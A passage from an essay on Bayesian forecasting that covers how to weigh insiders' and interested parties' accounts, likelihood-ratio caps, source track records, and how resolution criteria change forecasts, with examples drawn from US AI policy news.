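In later work, Fairfield and Charman give companies' public statements very little weight. Their *Bayesian reasoning for qualitative replication analysis* (2025) reassessed a study of why big oil companies supported moderate climate policies. The companies may have wanted an advantage for their natural gas over coal, or to head off harsher rules. A letter from five European companies to the United Nations climate body favoured the natural gas explanation by about 2.5 to 1, and a letter from Exxon to Trump favoured it by about 2 to 1. The strongest single piece of evidence was an action by four of the companies, which helped found a campaign for a carbon tax that would have replaced federal regulations. The campaign's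 first plan would also have shielded the companies from lawsuits. This favoured the harsher-rules explanation by about 16 to 1. Taken together, the evidence moved the odds on that explanation only from about 4 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1.

### Are the numbers false precision?

One objection is that the forecaster made these ratios up, and that doing arithmetic with them makes a guess look more reliable than it is. Fairfield and Charman accept much of this. They write that putting numbers on ambiguous judgments "may simply disguise that ambiguity with false precision". They also found that a day or two of workshops was not enough to teach the method, and that students' reasoning may get worse before it improves. To check their own analysis, they went through the Chilean evidence again in a different order, which should not change the result. For some explanations the two answers at first differed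 by several orders of magnitude, and they adjusted the numbers until the answers agreed.

Zaks (2022), in *Return to the Scene of the Crime*, tried the method on an imaginary murder with two suspects, Adam and Bertrand. The evidence was a sighting of Adam's car near the scene, Bertrand's receipt from a distant restaurant, and a voicemail in which Bertrand asked the victim to come to an office nearby. Zaks started with three equally likely explanations: Adam did it alone, Bertrand did it alone, or Bertrand lured the victim to Adam. The calculation gave the last a probability of 92 percent, though nothing connected the two men.

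Much of that result comes from the starting probabilities. If the conspiracy had started at 1 percent, with the rest split evenly between the two men acting alone, Zaks's own ratings of the evidence would have left it at 19 percent and put the probability that Adam acted alone at 80 percent. Starting from a base rate would have prevented the worst of the error, and repeating the calculation with different starting probabilities would have exposed it. The criticism still matters because equal starting probabilities are one of the options that Fairfield and Charman recommend.

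Avoiding numbers has drawbacks too. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested the claim that precise probabilities in foreign policy add only arbitrary detail. They used 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament and found that rounding the forecasts into categories like those used by intelligence analysts consistently made them less accurate. They also report that General David Gray, who worked on the Joint Chiefs' assessment of the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, still regretted in 1977 that he hadn't insisted on figures, because readers had misunderstood the word "fair" in the assessment. Because the tournament tested finished forecasts, it supports giving a probability for the order but only indirectly supports giving one for the lobbyist's honesty.

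The best protection is to show how much the answer depends on the guesses. Fairfield and Charman reran the Chilean case with nearly all their ratios cut fifty-fold, and Fairfield's explanation remained the more probable one unless a reader started at odds of about 10,000 to 1 against it. In the lobbyist's case, a range of 12 to 19 percent supports calling the order unlikely, but not claiming that 15 percent is a better estimate than 14. The statistician I. J. Good thought people could not reliably judge differences in odds smaller than about 5 to 4, so it isn't worth arguing over whether a ratio is 3 or 3.5.

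A forecaster should also limit how far any one account can move the estimate. The ratio can never exceed 1 divided by the chance that the speaker would tell the story if it were false. If a forecaster never puts that chance below 10 percent for an interested party, the ratio can't exceed 10, and no such account can raise a claim's probability from 10 percent to more than 53 percent. By this standard, Fairfield and Charman's ratio of 1,000 looks far too high. It implies that a politician would give that explanation falsely in only one interview out of 20,000, and John Dean's testimony suggests that sincere people make mistakes much more often than that. The cap will sometimes give too little weight to an excellent witness who has no documents.

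Numbers are perhaps most useful when two forecasters disagree. If one says 12 percent and the other says 30, they can compare inputs and may find they agree about the lobbyist but not about how often the president keeps his word. Fairfield and Charman think this is among the method's most valuable uses, and expect the method to add little when the evidence is overwhelming or very weak. They also recommend reporting the likelihood ratio separately, so that readers can apply it to their own starting probabilities. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of their later book, says it clarifies the logic even for scholars who prefer to use that logic without explicit numbers.

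### Two simpler rules

A busy forecaster could ignore insiders who have a stake in the outcome and lose little accuracy. When the right forecast is 15 percent, staying at 11 percent worsens the expected Brier score by the square of the gap, 0.0016. Taking the lobbyist at his word and forecasting 35 percent worsens it by 0.04, 25 times as much. Forecasters who are easily persuaded by podcasts would do better to ignore all such insiders.

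Ignoring accounts works about as well as the full procedure when the speaker has a strong interest, or when a promise is weak evidence of the outcome. It works badly with good witnesses. Ignoring the clerk would worsen the expected score by about 0.03, and by more if the president usually keeps his promises. A forecaster who ignored all such accounts would also have ignored the early report of Hegseth's threats to Anthropic.

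The other rule is to treat an account only as a lead. The forecaster doesn't change the forecast because of the account, but uses it to decide which document to look for, such as a draft order, a company filing or a notice in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules. In April 2025 a forecaster following this rule would have waited for Nvidia's filing instead of trusting the dinner story. The rule works about as well as the full procedure whenever a document is likely to appear before the question closes, and it takes much less judgment.

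Looking for documents instead fails when an official can act without publishing anything first, as Trump did when he banned Anthropic in a social media post. Then the forecaster has to put a number on the account or ignore it. A sensible compromise is to look for documents by default and use the full procedure when the decision could come before any document.

### Keeping a record of sources

The third step asks for the speaker's record, which hardly anybody keeps. A forecaster can start one with a spreadsheet. Each entry should go in on the day the speaker makes the claim, because people who reconstruct a record later will remember the striking successes and failures. Here are four entries from the cases above:

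| Speaker and date | Claim | Kind of claim | What tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 5 March 2026 | Productive talks with the Pentagon over the previous several days | Recent event | Michael's email of 4 March | Right |
| Michael, 17 March 2026 | Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off | Technical risk | Anthropic's sworn evidence; he dropped the claim a week later | Unsupported |
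| Unnamed sources, August 2026 | The White House would show companies its AI framework on the Tuesday | Scheduled event | The meeting took place | Right |
| Andreessen, November 2024 | Officials planned to limit AI to a few large companies | Intention, no date | Nothing so far | Cannot score |

The column for the kind of claim keeps a forecaster from trusting a source's predictions just because their accounts of meetings have been accurate. Untestable claims need a separate count, because a source with five correct claims and forty untestable ones has a very thin record, even though none of their claims has been proven false.

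A raw success rate is also misleading, because some claims are easy. Suppose a source has made ten testable claims that the forecaster thought, on average, 20 percent likely beforehand, and six proved true. A rough likelihood ratio for this source is:

$$\frac{0.6/0.4}{0.2/0.8}=6$$

The ratio would have been 2.7 if four of the ten claims had proved true and 16 if eight had, so ten claims are too few to estimate it precisely. A cautious forecaster can add ten imaginary claims that prove true at the same rate as those of similar speakers. If that rate is three in ten, the combined record is nine true claims out of twenty, and the ratio falls to about 3.3. The imaginary claims matter less as real ones accumulate.

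An insider's track record can cover only claims that somebody could check, and insiders usually know which claims those are. A good record is therefore a much weaker reason to trust their accounts of private remarks than to trust their checkable claims.

### When only a participant can say what happened

For some forecast questions, the only evidence of the outcome is also an insider's word. The AI testing framework that the White House kept secret in August 2026 is an example. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agencies had a 70 percent chance of finishing it on time. An official would announce success 95 percent of the time if they had finished and 60 percent of the time if they hadn't. If the resolution criteria accept an official's statement, the right forecast is:

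$$0.70\times 0.95+0.30\times 0.60=0.845$$

If the criteria require a published text, and the government would publish a finished framework on time only one time in five, the right forecast is 14 percent. Two forecasters could agree completely about the agencies and still forecast 85 and 14 percent because they had read different rules. The forecaster also has to predict what the person resolving the question will accept.

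Question writers can avoid most of the trouble by asking about something outsiders can see. For the data-centre order, the rule might be: "Yes if the president signs an executive order between 1 January and 31 March that directs agencies to shorten permit reviews for data centres, and its text appears on the White House website or in the Federal Register by 14 April. A statement that he has signed one does not count without the text." The 14 April deadline allows for slow publication, and the last sentence prevents a lobbyist's claim from settling the question.

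When the parties are unlikely to publish a text, the rule should specify whose statements count and what happens if the parties contradict each other. For Bessent's claim that Trump and Xi agreed on human involvement in military decisions, a fair rule might require either a joint text or statements from both governments that each mention the military. A rule that accepts "credible reports" should specify whether three articles quoting the same official count as three reports.

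Questions about what was said in private are harder, because a recording can prove that somebody made a promise, but almost nothing can prove that he didn't. Suppose a forecasting site asks whether the president made a promise that a lobbyist says he made, and the question resolves no unless a recording or a note from the time becomes public by December. A forecaster who thinks there is a 25 percent chance that he made the promise, and a 10 percent chance that such a record would then become public in time, should answer 2.5 percent. A reader who took that figure as the forecaster's estimate of the chance that the lobbyist was telling the truth would be too low by a factor of ten.
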